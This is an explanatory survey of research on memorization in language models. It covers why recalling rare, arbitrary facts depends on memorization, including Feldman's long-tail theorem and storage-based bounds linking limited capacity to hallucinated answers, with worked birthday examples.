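# Suppressing memorization and keeping rare facts in language models

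## Rare facts, memorization and false answers

Language models produce text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage will continue. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which many people now use to look things up. Some answers rely on general patterns, such as those of spelling, grammar or addition. But a stranger's date of birth cannot be inferred from their name, job or home town, so a model that cannot look it up can state it correctly only by luck or because it retained the date from its training text. Retaining particular items like this is called memorization.

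Developers have reasons to reduce memorization, since models can recite copyrighted books and private data word for word, and some researchers blame memorization for confident false answers. But a method that weakens memorization may also make a model worse at recalling true facts that appeared only a few times in the training text.

### From training text to answers

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model on an enormous body of text and compare each prediction with the token that follows. The penalty for a bad prediction is called the loss. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token,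 so it is 0 if that probability was 1, about 0.7 if it was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses invented people as examples, including Mia Holdner, whose birthday is 1 April. Suppose that one obituary in the training text gives this date and no other page does. A model with no record of Holdner can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the 365 days of the year, which gives a loss of about 5.9 if the date counts as a single token. If the weights store the date, the loss at that point can fall almost to zero. Learning a general rule of grammar lowers the total loss far more, because the rule helps on millions of sentences rather than one.

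Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text in the style of its training text. Alignment training, which many papers call post-training, turns it into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers, have it write its own, have people or another model rate them, and adjust the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. They want the assistant to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and stop confidently stating falsehoods.

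When someone then asks for Holdner's birthday, the model may have to answer from its weights alone, which is called closed-book recall. In open-book answering, the obituary is in the prompt, because the user pasted it there or a search system fetched it, and the model only has to find the date. Retrieval of this kind moves facts out of the weights, as *The Cost of Compression* (2026) points out, and the difficulty becomes finding the right text and checking it.

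### Guessing and declining

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model gives as fact. For example, Adam Tauman Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, a large openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

The model could have abstained by saying something like "I don't know". But models can also over-refuse, declining questions they would have answered correctly. Whether a false answer or an over-refusal is worse depends on the use. The way developers' tests score unanswered questions partly determines which mistake they end up training into a model.

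A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Similarly, when a calibrated weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A calibrated model can still hallucinate. For example, a model with no information about Mia Holdner might give every date a 1 in 365 probability of being her birthday. Those probabilities are calibrated, but if the model has to complete the sentence "Mia Holdner's birthday is" by drawing a date from them, it will write a false one 364 times out of 365, and the sentence won't show the user how uncertain the model was.

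### Three things called memorization

In their survey *SoK*, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) found many partly conflicting definitions of memorization in machine learning. Much of the confusion about rare facts comes from switching between three of these definitions, and Holdner's obituary illustrates the differences well.

Verbatim memorization is the ability to reproduce training text word for word when given its opening. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* by giving a model the first 64 tokens of a training passage and checking whether it produced the next 48 exactly. A model that passes this test on the obituary reproduces the paragraph, including the date, but may still fail to answer correctly when asked for Holdner's birthday.

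Factual memorization means knowing a text's content in wordings other than the original. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, test for it with questions about facts that a model has seen only inside documents. Here the model answers "1 April" but may be unable to reproduce a single sentence of the obituary. This knowledge may still depend on wording. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model can give inconsistent answers to paraphrases with the same meaning.

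The remaining sense of memorization is how much a model's accuracy depends on a single training example. To measure this, one can train the model many times with the obituary and many times without it, and compare how often it gets the date right. If it succeeds in 90% of the runs with the obituary and in 1 of 365 without, then nearly all of its accuracy depends on that one page. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) calls this difference counterfactual memorization. Removing one page that gives Einstein's birthday changes nothing, because many others give the date. A model can therefore give both birthdays equally accurately, even though only Holdner's depends on a single example. A model may also recite a stock legal notice perfectly without depending on any single copy of it.

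The word "memorization" without an adjective is best kept for this dependence of a correct output on a particular training example. It differs from overfitting, in which a model's performance on new data starts to get worse as training continues. Usynin and his co-authors distinguish the two because memorizing some rare examples improves performance on new data.

An experiment by Kirchenbauer's team, though imperfect, also indicates that near-perfect fit to a text does not guarantee usable knowledge of its contents. The team had GPT-4o write documents about invented events in five styles, from news articles to blog posts, along with structured lists of the same events' details. They then continued training existing Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented material and 95% ordinary web text, and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. The lists drove the training loss close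 to zero but helped least with the questions, while the varied documents helped more. There were far fewer lists than documents, however, so training repeated the lists more often. Accuracy also rose on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training, so some of the gain must have come from picking up the style and typical content of the invented material.

### The long tail

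Text mentions a few things very often and most things rarely. Researchers call the rarely mentioned things the long tail. Even countries follow this pattern. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports how often 215 countries and territories appear in the pretraining text of OLMo-2 13B, an open model. A small group, including the United States and France, appears very often, and the vast majority appear far less often.

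It is much longer for people, places and works at large. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing a model's knowledge back to its training data, includes a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens that mentions 7.3 million distinct entities. About 4.3 million of them have at least one hyperlink pointing to them:

| Links to the entity in the corpus | Entities | Share of linked entities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 993,000 | 23% |
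| 2 to 10 | 2.2 million | 51% |
| 11 to 100 | 967,000 | 22% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 141,000 | 3% |
| More than 1,000 | 13,000 | 0.3% |

Three-quarters of these entities have ten links or fewer. Links undercount mentions, since the corpus contains 400 million mentions and only 115 million links. An entity with one link may therefore be mentioned several times. But a fact about an entity can be rarer than the entity itself. A minor politician with two hundred mentions may have a birthday that the corpus states once. A table of single facts would probably show an even larger share at the lowest counts.

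A rare fact is a true statement that appears only a few times in the training data, and a singleton is one that appears exactly once. A fact is arbitrary if nobody could infer it from other knowledge. Einstein's birthday is arbitrary but common. The sum of two particular seven-digit numbers may never appear in the training data, but it isn't arbitrary because it follows from the rules of addition. Holdner's birthday is both rare and arbitrary, and facts of that kind lead models to give false answers.

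*PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that the rarer a concept is in the pretraining data, the more likely a model is to fabricate information about it. In the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) add that models often answer questions about obscure topics with fluent false statements when they should express uncertainty. Errors in the training data cannot be the whole explanation. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use a simplified mathematical setting with error-free text to show that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a pretrained model can be expected to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. They also note that models rarely make mistakes about country capitals, which all appear repeatedly.

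### The dispute

Researchers agree that models memorize. They disagree about whether to want less of it.

On one view, knowing a rare fact just means having memorized it. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, argue that a general rule cannot replace the arbitrary facts to which it applies. A model can learn that everyone has a birthday and that obituaries tend to mention it, but it cannot work out from this that a particular person was born on 1 April. *The Cost of Compression* reaches the same conclusion for a setting where the answers to different questions are independent, so a correct answer has to come from stored information. If this is right, a method that suppresses memorization indiscriminately will make a model less accurate on rare facts. But Xu and colleagues distinguish memory of the facts themselves from what they call excess memorization, a leftover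 record of which examples were in the training set. A model could in principle lose that record and keep every fact.

The opposing view rests partly on how memorized solutions fail when a question departs from the stored pattern. Zhang (2025), in *Generalization or Memorization*, describes a memorizing model as a lookup table that is inherently brittle and prone to fluent, confident falsehoods. His main example is grokking, in which a small network trained on an arithmetic-like task first memorizes its training examples and only much later, rather suddenly, learns a rule that also works on new ones. On this view, training should push models toward the rule. Memorization may also take up capacity that a model needs to generalize. The smallest model in *Too Big to Think* (2025) could extend arithmetic to unseen sums when trained on arithmetic alone, but failed at both tasks when trained on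 arithmetic and facts together. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, has suggested that AI agents might do better with "less knowledge or less memory", provided that developers keep a "cognitive core".

The point about space is sound, and Xu and colleagues derive the same competition between rules and facts from their own mathematics. The point about brittleness is harder to apply to rare facts, because a network can find a rule for arithmetic but not for a person's birthday. Zhang's remedy illustrates this difficulty. It trains a detector to recognize memorization from a model's internal activity, then pushes that activity toward the state typical of multi-step reasoning. Zhang reports gains in logical consistency and factual accuracy. But his examples of memorization include trivia questions with a single well-known answer,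 so the state the method steers away from includes correct recall of facts. His example of a memorized falsehood is a common misconception, which people repeat often, unlike a fact from one obituary.

A model that has only general rules can either abstain when asked for Holdner's birthday or guess, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Discouraging memorization can therefore reduce false answers about facts like this one only if the model also learns to decline when it has nothing stored. Otherwise, it replaces a true date with an invented one. Critics of memorization have a good reply, which is that the one obituary might contain a misprint. Usynin and his co-authors, following Vitaly Feldman, note that a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable from a useful rare one during training, so a model that reliably stores facts it has seen only once will store the false ones too.

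Part of the disagreement also comes from treating two aims, stopping recitation and removing factual knowledge, as one. A publisher may want a model to stop reciting a novel but have no objection to its knowing who wrote the book. Kirchenbauer and colleagues regard verbatim copying as the main copyright problem, and factual memorization as something users almost always want. But the two may be hard to separate in a model's weights. When Merullo and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire edited a model's weights to suppress recitation, the model also got worse at closed-book questions, which require recalling facts, but held up on open-book questions, which supply them. They chose what to remove by its curvature, roughly how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. They place a fact such as the capital of France somewhere between recitation and reasoning, because it is specific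 but not tied to any particular sentence. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that memorization also overlaps with general reasoning. The parts of a network that handled memorized wrong answers appeared to include the parts that did the general computation, so removing the former might damage the latter.

It is less clear how much of this sharing is unavoidable. Goodfire describes its edit as immature and at times heavy-handed, and a more precise edit might remove the obituary's wording but keep the birthday.

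## Why accuracy on rare cases requires memorization

Even a very precise edit could only separate a fact from its wording. A more basic question is whether training could avoid memorizing rare examples without losing accuracy. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) answers this for a simplified setting. It was prompted by a puzzle about image classifiers, networks that label pictures as "bird" or "bus", for example. These networks typically got 95 to 100% of their training pictures right, but often only 50 to 80% of new ones. They even fitted pictures that people had plainly mislabelled. Standard theory treats this as a fault that regularization, meaning any pressure in training towards simpler solutions, should correct. Feldman argued that when data have a long tail, the most accurate method has to fit such examples.

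### Feldman's argument

Feldman gives each training example a memorization score, using the same difference as counterfactual memorization. The score is how often models give the example's label after training on the full training set, minus how often they give it after training without that example. In the earlier birthday case, Mia Holdner's obituary scores about 0.9. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score passes a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. The sum of two large numbers scores near zero even if the model always gets it right, because the model can learn the same rule from other sums.

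Feldman's argument also assumes that the data consist of many subpopulations, such as buses seen from behind or a single species of bird, and that a few are common and most are rare. The training method may have approximate information about the overall distribution of frequencies, but not about which subpopulation has which frequency. For many subpopulations, it also can't reliably predict the label without training on at least one member.

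A subpopulation that appears exactly once among n training examples may be what Feldman calls atypical, with a true frequency of around 1/n. Or it may be an outlier, far rarer than 1/n, which appeared only because there are so many outliers that some were bound to. Memorizing an atypical example improves future accuracy because its subpopulation will probably appear again, while memorizing an outlier gains almost nothing. The two can't be distinguished from a single example, so a training method has to memorize both to get the gain.

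The resulting theorem puts a price on each singleton that a model fails to fit:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the model gets wrong

Here τ₁ is the average true frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once (singletons). It equals E[α²(1−α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1−α)^(n−1)], where E averages over the possible frequencies α. The term α(1−α)^(n−1) is proportional to the chance that a subpopulation of frequency α appears exactly once, so the formula weights each frequency by how likely it is to produce a singleton. The proof relies on labels carrying no information about frequencies. Any singleton a model gets wrong therefore has an expected frequency of τ₁, and the model will be wrong again whenever that subpopulation comes up. The full theorem adds similar terms for subpopulations that appear twice, three times and so on.

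A small example about birthdays, adapted from one of Feldman's, shows the size of the effect. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 pages that each give one person's birthday. It is later asked about people at the same rates as the pages mention them. Half of all mentions go to 500 minor public figures and the other half to 500,000 strangers.

| | Minor figures | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 500 | 500,000 |
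| Chance that a page or question is about a given person | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| People expected to appear on exactly one page | 184 | 500 |
| Chance that the next question is about one of those people | 18.4% | 0.05% |

The roughly 684 singletons account for about 18.5% of future questions, so τ₁ is about 0.00027. A model that retains every date from the pages answers about 32% of questions correctly. If it forgets the singletons' dates and guesses instead, its accuracy falls to about 13%. Forgetting only the 500 strangers would lower accuracy by just 0.05 percentage points, but nothing on the pages marks them as strangers.

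Feldman also considers a smoother long tail, in which each subpopulation's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons. If there are ten equally common labels, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and failing to fit the singletons adds about 7 percentage points to that.

Anything that limits memorization, including strong regularization and compressing a model, should therefore reduce accuracy, especially on rare groups. Feldman points to differentially private training, which guarantees that no single example can change the model much. One such method reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, against 92.8% for ordinary training. Private training also adds noise, so lost memorization may not explain the whole gap. But Feldman cites work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues in which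 the pictures that private models got wrong were mostly atypical or outliers.

Arpit and colleagues (2017), however, concluded that learning doesn't need memorization, because some kinds of regularization made networks worse at fitting random labels with little effect on their accuracy on real ones. Feldman replies that nearly all of their regularized networks still memorized a great deal, since they fitted the real training labels almost perfectly but got at most 78% of test pictures right. Only two techniques left a noticeable share of the training labels unfitted, and with those two, test accuracy fell along with the ability to fit random labels.

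### Removing memorized images

Feldman's theorem is about an idealized distribution. To see whether real networks behave this way, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated memorization scores for entire image datasets. They trained each network on a random 70% of the data, then scored each example by comparing the networks trained with it to those trained without it. This avoided removing each of 50,000 examples in turn and retraining, which would have taken millions of training runs. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes.

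About 32% of the ImageNet training examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, but the high-scoring group included mislabelled and unrecognizable pictures, and removing those might be expected to improve accuracy.

Feldman and Zhang also tested more directly whether single training pictures affected accuracy on single test pictures. They searched for pairs from the same class in which the training picture had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and training on it raised accuracy on the test picture by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet and 1,015 in CIFAR-100. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test pictures, about 3% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended strongly on only one training picture.

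They then removed the influential training pictures from CIFAR-100 and retrained. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test pictures in the pairs fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Memorizing the removed pictures therefore helped with a few similar pictures and hardly at all with anything else, as Feldman's model predicts.

Some of this benefit comes from how people assembled the collections. When a training picture raised accuracy on a test picture by more than 40 percentage points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of those pairs showed similar objects in unrelated photographs. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, produced only 35 pairs. This also fits the theory, since the set has a short tail, with little variety and many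 examples per digit.

Feldman and Zhang also checked where in the network memorization takes place. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained only that layer on random subsets. Only 38 examples then had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. Most of the memorization was in the layers before the last one, so resetting the last layer would not remove it.

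### Storing details that turn out not to matter

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that, for some tasks, a network must store nearly all of an example to fit its label, even though the label is only a small part of the example.

In one of their tasks, each example is a string of d bits that belongs to a cluster. Each cluster fixes a few of the bits, and the rest are random. If a training set contains only one string from a cluster, nothing in it distinguishes the fixed bits from the random ones. To recognize another member later, the model has to compare the new string with the old one across a large share of the positions, most of which are noise. In another task, meant as a simplified version of text prediction, each subpopulation has its own reference string. At test time, the model sees the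 beginning of that string, with some errors, and has to predict the next bit. Since the beginning may end at any point, the model has to retain the whole string it saw in training.

For both tasks, a model with close to the best possible accuracy must store a fixed fraction of all the information in its training set, on the order of nd bits for n examples, in addition to anything it stores about the clusters or reference strings themselves. This result applies to every training method and every type of model. The stored details can also leak. Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers on artificial data from the cluster task and, by querying the classifiers, recovered over 97% of the singletons' bits on average.

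An obituary poses a similar problem. When a model trains on it once, there is no way to predict whether someone will later ask for Holdner's birthday, her school or her dog's name, so even the dog's name may turn out to be relevant.

More data reduces the need for memorization. The lower bound of Brown and colleagues depends on singletons, which vanish once there are enough examples for every subpopulation to appear several times. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) analyzes how much memorization is needed between these two extremes. It defines excess memorization as the information a model contains about its training examples beyond what it contains about the source that produced them. In the paper's main problem, a model sees n points from a bell-shaped cluster in d dimensions and must decide whether a new point belongs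 to that cluster.

The proof bounds how much a training point reveals about a new one. Two points from the same cluster are only slightly similar, so each bit the model retains about a single training point yields at most about 1/d of a bit about a new point, where d is the number of dimensions. Classifying the new point correctly taksome fixed amount of information, so the model must retain on the order of d bits. With n training points from the cluster, each retained bit yields up to about n/d of a bit, so the model needs to retain only about d/n bits. For example, with 10,000 dimensions, it must retain on the order of 10,000 bits after one example and 1,000 after ten. More examples help because their random parts average out, leaving what they have in common.

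How fast the requirement falls depends on the problem. In the bit-string task of Brown and colleagues, it falls by a factor of about four with each additional example, because a position whose value differs between two members of a cluster can't be one of the fixed ones. In a version of the bell-shaped problem that uses bits instead of continuous values, excess memorization can fall almost to zero once the number of examples is somewhat larger than √d. These amounts are per cluster, and Feldman and colleagues show that the total across many clusters can stay close to the size of the whole training set even when every cluster has at least two examples, because each still has only a few.

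### From image labels to facts

Feldman's theorem applies more directly to birthdays than to photographs. In its basic version, the data are unrelated items with labels, and the same items come up again later, much like birthdays. A classifier rarely sees exactly the same photograph twice, so for images Feldman has to add an assumption, which he calls coupling, that a model that gets one member of a subpopulation right will tend to get the others right.

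The benefit of memorizing is narrower for facts, though. A memorized picture of an unusual bus helps with every similar bus, whereas Holdner's birthday helps only when someone asks for it, so the value of storing it depends on how often people ask. Feldman's theorem assumes that this rate matches the frequency in the training data, but people don't choose their questions by sampling web pages. Nobody may ever ask about most of the people who appear on the web only once, and forgetting them would then reduce accuracy on users' questions less than the theorem implies. Forgetting a side effect of a rare drug would reduce it more, because the side effect may appear in only two documents yet be what most patients taking the drug want to know.

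"I don't know" also counts as an error in Feldman's theorem. The theorem shows that a model without memorized singletons must be less accurate, but such a model need not make more false statements, because it could decline those questions. Kalai and colleagues' estimate of hallucinations uses a count of the same kind of singleton, but applies to models that answer anyway. Feldman's theorem covers only what a model learns in training, so it is not an argument against looking facts up.

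In the work of Feldman and colleagues, the required memorization falls as more pages state a fact, but the model still has to store the fact. A birthday is one of 365 possibilities, so specifying it takes about 8.5 bits whether one page gives it or a hundred do. Feldman and colleagues count those bits as information about the source of the data, not as excess. If ten differently worded pages gave Holdner's birthday, a model could drop the phrasing of each and keep the date they share. Each page's memorization score would fall towards zero, as with Einstein's birthday, but the weights would still have to hold the date.

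### Using memorized facts in new questions

Two papers from 2026 describe experiments in which models used memorized items for more than answering one exact question. These results suggest that memorizing and generalizing are not opposites.

In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2026) trained small networks to add three digits, each shown as a picture. They also chose ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten letters from many alphabets, gave each a value from 0 to 9, and put each into the training data exactly once. Each test example contained two of these characters, which never appeared together in training. A network that processed each picture separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18. They then trained it again with strong weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero. Its training loss rose only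 from 0.0004 to 0.0245, but its test loss rose to 2.87.

Networks that fit the training data slightly worse were much worse at combining rare items. Zhou and colleagues explain why memorization can help in a simpler, linear model. Most training examples contain at most one rare feature. The many examples with no rare feature determine the effect of the common ones. Subtracting that effect from an example with one rare feature leaves the rare feature's effect, so one example is enough to use that feature in any combination. This depends on the architecture, however. A network that mixed the three pictures from its first layer onwards had a test loss of about 23 with or without weight decay. The test also reused the same ten drawings, so it measured how well networks combined memorized items, not whether they recognized new drawings of them.

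In the other paper, *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) invented facts, such as that Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross. They trained language models to produce the second name when given the first name followed by a meaningless symbol. After 20 passes over 100 facts for each of five relations, a small Qwen model answered ordinary questions about these facts with an accuracy of 0.36. They then trained it for one more pass on 50 of the facts for each relation, phrased as questions such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?". Accuracy rose to 0.76, including on facts left out of this step. The model could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

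More thorough memorization led to better results. For facts about authors, accuracy on new wordings was 0.35 after three passes of rote learning, 0.89 after six and 0.98 after ten, with the same brief training following each. With ten passes, Wu and colleagues still reached 0.75 when they then trained on only a single fact with a single question, repeated eight times.

The model had already memorized every fact in the test, so it generalized to new wordings, not to unknown facts. Still, the result weakens the claim that rote memory is useless outside its original wording. It also gives a kind of coupling for facts, since one stored pair of names can answer many related questions. A singleton from pretraining, which appears only once in an enormous body of text, may be much harder to use in this way than a fact repeated ten or twenty times.

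### When memorizing a rare example does not pay

The argument is weaker when labels are unreliable. Feldman extends the theorem to this case by multiplying the extra error from not fitting a singleton by a margin, which is the probability that its recorded label is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative. For a yes-or-no question with a source that is right 60% of the time, the margin is 0.2, so ignoring the source adds only a fifth as much error as ignoring one that is always right. If the rest of the data make another answer more likely, fitting the recorded label increases the expected error. This happens with a mislabelled picture of an ordinary bus, because thousands of other pictures show what a bus looks like.

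Suppose a website gets birthdays right only 10% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other dates. Its date for Holdner is still far more likely than any other single date, so a model that maximizes accuracy should memorize it. That model would then give a false birthday nine times out of ten. Accuracy alone favours storing almost any evidence about an arbitrary fact, so a model has to express doubt or decline to answer to avoid turning poor evidence into hallucinations.

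The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers too often fail to distinguish valid rare examples from errors, so methods meant to suppress noise also discard the valid examples. It describes a possible way to tell them apart, by checking whether independently trained models agree about an example. This may work for an unusual bus, which has something in common with other buses. It is less promising for a birthday, because models that never saw the obituary can only guess the date, regardless of whether the obituary printed it correctly. The reliability of the source would be better evidence, but Feldman's basic model leaves it out.

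The argument also fails if the rare items seen in training almost never appear again. Feldman proves that memorizing singletons barely improves accuracy when there is a wide gap in the frequencies, with some items very common, the rest extremely rare and none around 1/n. If 20 celebrities replace the 500 minor figures in the birthday example, and each celebrity is the subject of one page in 40, all 20 will almost certainly appear many times, so practically every singleton is a stranger. There are still about 500 singletons, half of the training data, but forgetting all of them lowers accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

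Text doesn't seem to have such a gap. In the LMEnt corpus, frequency rises gradually from the rarest entities to more common ones. Some of the people and places that appear once in a training set like this would appear again in more text of the same kind. We can't tell from counts of training text whether users would also ask about them.

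## How limited storage ties recall to false claims

A model needs storage to keep singletons, and its weights have limited capacity. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) prove that under a common training objective, the most space-efficient model still recognizes every true claim but also accepts some false ones with the same confidence. Forgetting some facts instead would leave it unable to answer some questions, but would not make it accept false claims.

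The analysis treats knowing facts as testing whether a claim is on a list. The pool of plausible claims, such as "Mia Holdner was born on 1 April" and "Mia Holdner was born on 2 April", is enormous, and a small random selection of them is true. The model is trained on all the true claims, then scores one claim at a time between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true. Recall is the share of true claims that the model accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of false claims it accepts.

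In this closed world, every true claim appears in training and everything else is false. In Kalai and colleagues' account, models make errors about facts that their training text covers too little. Here no fact is missing, so errors can only come from a lack of storage. Bloom filters, compact data structures that check whether an item is on a list, have the same problem. A Bloom filter never rejects a listed item, but it accepts a few unlisted ones.

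### The cost of a fact in bits

Suppose the weights have room for only 5 bits about Holdner's birthday, but the full date takes about 8.5. Five bits can distinguish 32 possibilities, so the model could divide the year into 32 fixed groups of about 11 dates and store only which group contains the birthday, 1 April. It would then accept 1 April if someone proposed it, but it would also accept the ten or so other dates in that group, because the weights hold no information that distinguishes them.

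Guo and Li prove how much storage the best possible scheme needs. The minimum number of bits per fact is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's scores on true claims and its scores on false ones. To calculate it, take the score of a true claim and work out how many times more common that score is among true claims than among false ones. Then take the base-2 logarithm of that ratio and average over all true claims. If a model accepts every true claim and 1 in 32 false ones, acceptance is 32 times more common among true claims, so the cost is log₂ 32, or 5 bits. For full recall and a false-positive rate of e, the formula is:

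bits per fact = log₂(1/e)

Suppose we generate acceptance rules at random, each of which accepts any given claim with probability e. A rule accepts all n true claims with probability eⁿ, so finding one that does takes about (1/e)ⁿ attempts. Recording which attempt succeeded takes n × log₂(1/e) bits. The successful rule still accepts a share e of the false claims, because the search never checked them.

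The formula assumes that false claims vastly outnumber true ones, so it doesn't include the size of the pool. Each extra bit per fact halves the false-positive rate, so a rate of zero would take unlimited storage. Birthdays are different because each has only 364 wrong dates to exclude. Xu and colleagues prove a version of the bound for pools of limited size, and the last column of this table applies it to birthdays.

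| Bits per birthday | False claims accepted at full recall | Wrong dates accepted, by the simple formula | Wrong dates accepted, allowing for only 365 dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 91 | 90 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 11.4 | 10.4 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.4 | 0 |

At 10 bits, the simple formula still leaves about 0.4 wrong dates per person. But 8.5 bits are enough to store the date itself, which rules out every wrong date. The formula works better for facts with practically unlimited alternatives, such as serial numbers or the details of a court case. Guo and Li also assume that the facts have no pattern, but many real facts do. For example, a first name narrows down someone's likely age, and a model needs fewer bits for whatever it can infer.

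Accepting a true claim is also easier than producing it. With 5 bits per birthday, a model can have perfect recall in Guo and Li's sense. But if someone asks when Holdner was born and the model picks one of the roughly 11 dates it can't rule out, it will be right only about 9% of the time.

### Giving up some recall

A model can reduce its false positives by recognizing fewer facts. Xu and colleagues give a lower limit on the false-positive rate for any recall a:

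false-positive rate ≥ exp(−(R + h(a)) / a)

R is the storage per fact in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and h(a) equals −a ln a − (1−a) ln(1−a), which is zero at full recall and peaks at 0.69 nats at half recall. With 5 bits per fact, or 3.47 nats, the limit at full recall is 1 in 32, as before. At half recall, the limit is exp(−(3.47 + 0.69)/0.5), or 1 in 4,096.

Halving recall therefore lowers the limit by a factor of 128. Most of this reduction comes from concentrating the storage on fewer facts. A model that stores only half of the facts, chosen in advance, has 10 bits for each, which brings the rate down to 1 in 1,024. The remaining factor of four comes from the freedom to drop whichever facts are hardest to fit. The term h(a) accounts for this freedom.

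When the pool is unlimited, a model that recognizes any fixed share of the facts always has some false positives. It can avoid them with birthdays because the number of possible dates is limited. For example, a model with 5 bits per person could store the full dates for the first 59% of people in alphabetical order, decline to answer about everyone else, and never accept a wrong date.

### Why a threshold can fail

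Developers can't always make this trade after training by accepting only claims with a high score. Guo and Li's analysis of the log-loss explains why. This loss is −ln x for a true claim with score x, and −ln(1−x) for a false claim with that score. Guo and Li prove that only one pattern of scores is optimal for a fixed amount of storage: all true claims get the same high score, a fraction of the false claims get exactly that score too, and the remaining false claims get zero. The fraction depends only on the storage. With 5 bits per fact, it is 1 in 32, however heavily training penalizes false positives compared with missed facts.

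In the date example, any date outside the stored group is false, so the model can safely give it a score of zero. The model cannot distinguish the true date from the others in the group, so it must give them all the same score. How training weights the two kinds of error determines only how high that score is. If training gives true and false claims equal weight, the best shared score is 32/33, or about 97%. A threshold of 90% then accepts the true date and every false one in the group, while a threshold of 98% rejects them all. Rejecting half of the accepted claims at random would halve recall but only reduce the false-positive rate from 1 in 32 to 1 in 64.

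A model could also store more bits about some facts than about others, which would produce a range of scores that a threshold could divide. Guo and Li's proof implies that uneven storage gives a worse log-loss for the same total storage.

The optimum changes if the model makes yes-or-no decisions and is scored on how many are wrong. It can then give up some facts to recognize the others more reliably. In principle, it can reach a false-claim rate of 1 in 4,096 at half recall, but only if its storage is arranged for that purpose. The same limit applies to every decision procedure that relies on the weights alone, including a series of self-checks that ends in a single score, but not to procedures that look facts up.

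The figure of 97% depends on a training mixture in which half of the claims are true. If the model were trained on dates in their natural proportions, with 364 false dates for each true one, the best shared score would be only about 9%. Xu and colleagues prove that a high threshold keeps false positives low when scores are calibrated for the mixture of claims that people ask about. For birthdays, a threshold of 90% would accept at most about 1 in 3,300 wrong dates. But it would also reject every true date in this example, so a low false positive rate doesn't guarantee useful recall.

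Pretraining also doesn't train a model to judge claims, and the next-token loss doesn't determine whether a model stores every fact partially or stores some fully and others not at all. With an average of 5 bits per birthday, a model could narrow everyone's birthday to a group of dates, which would give an average loss at the date of about 2.4 nats. It could also store the full date for 59% of people and nothing for the others. The loss would then be zero for the first set and 5.9 for the second, which also averages 2.4. Hallucinations would be much easier to prevent in the second model. Its probability would be concentrated on one date when it had stored the birthday and spread over the whole year when it hadn't, so a threshold could separate the two cases.

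### Tests on trained networks

Guo and Li checked whether networks trained on the log-loss come close to the predicted pattern. They generated 15,145 random 15-letter strings to serve as facts and trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to tell these from other random strings. The networks had between 8,767 and 33,085 weights. Each training step used all the facts and an equal number of new false strings.

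When the true strings' scores clustered at a high value, some false strings scored in the same range. The networks used about 12% more storage than the most economical scheme with the same errors. They matched that scheme less closely when training put little weight on the true strings, because the scores of both true and false strings then spread out. Raising that weight increased recall but sharply raised false positives, and the networks stored less information per string. Guo and Li therefore advise developers to emphasize rejecting false claims during training.

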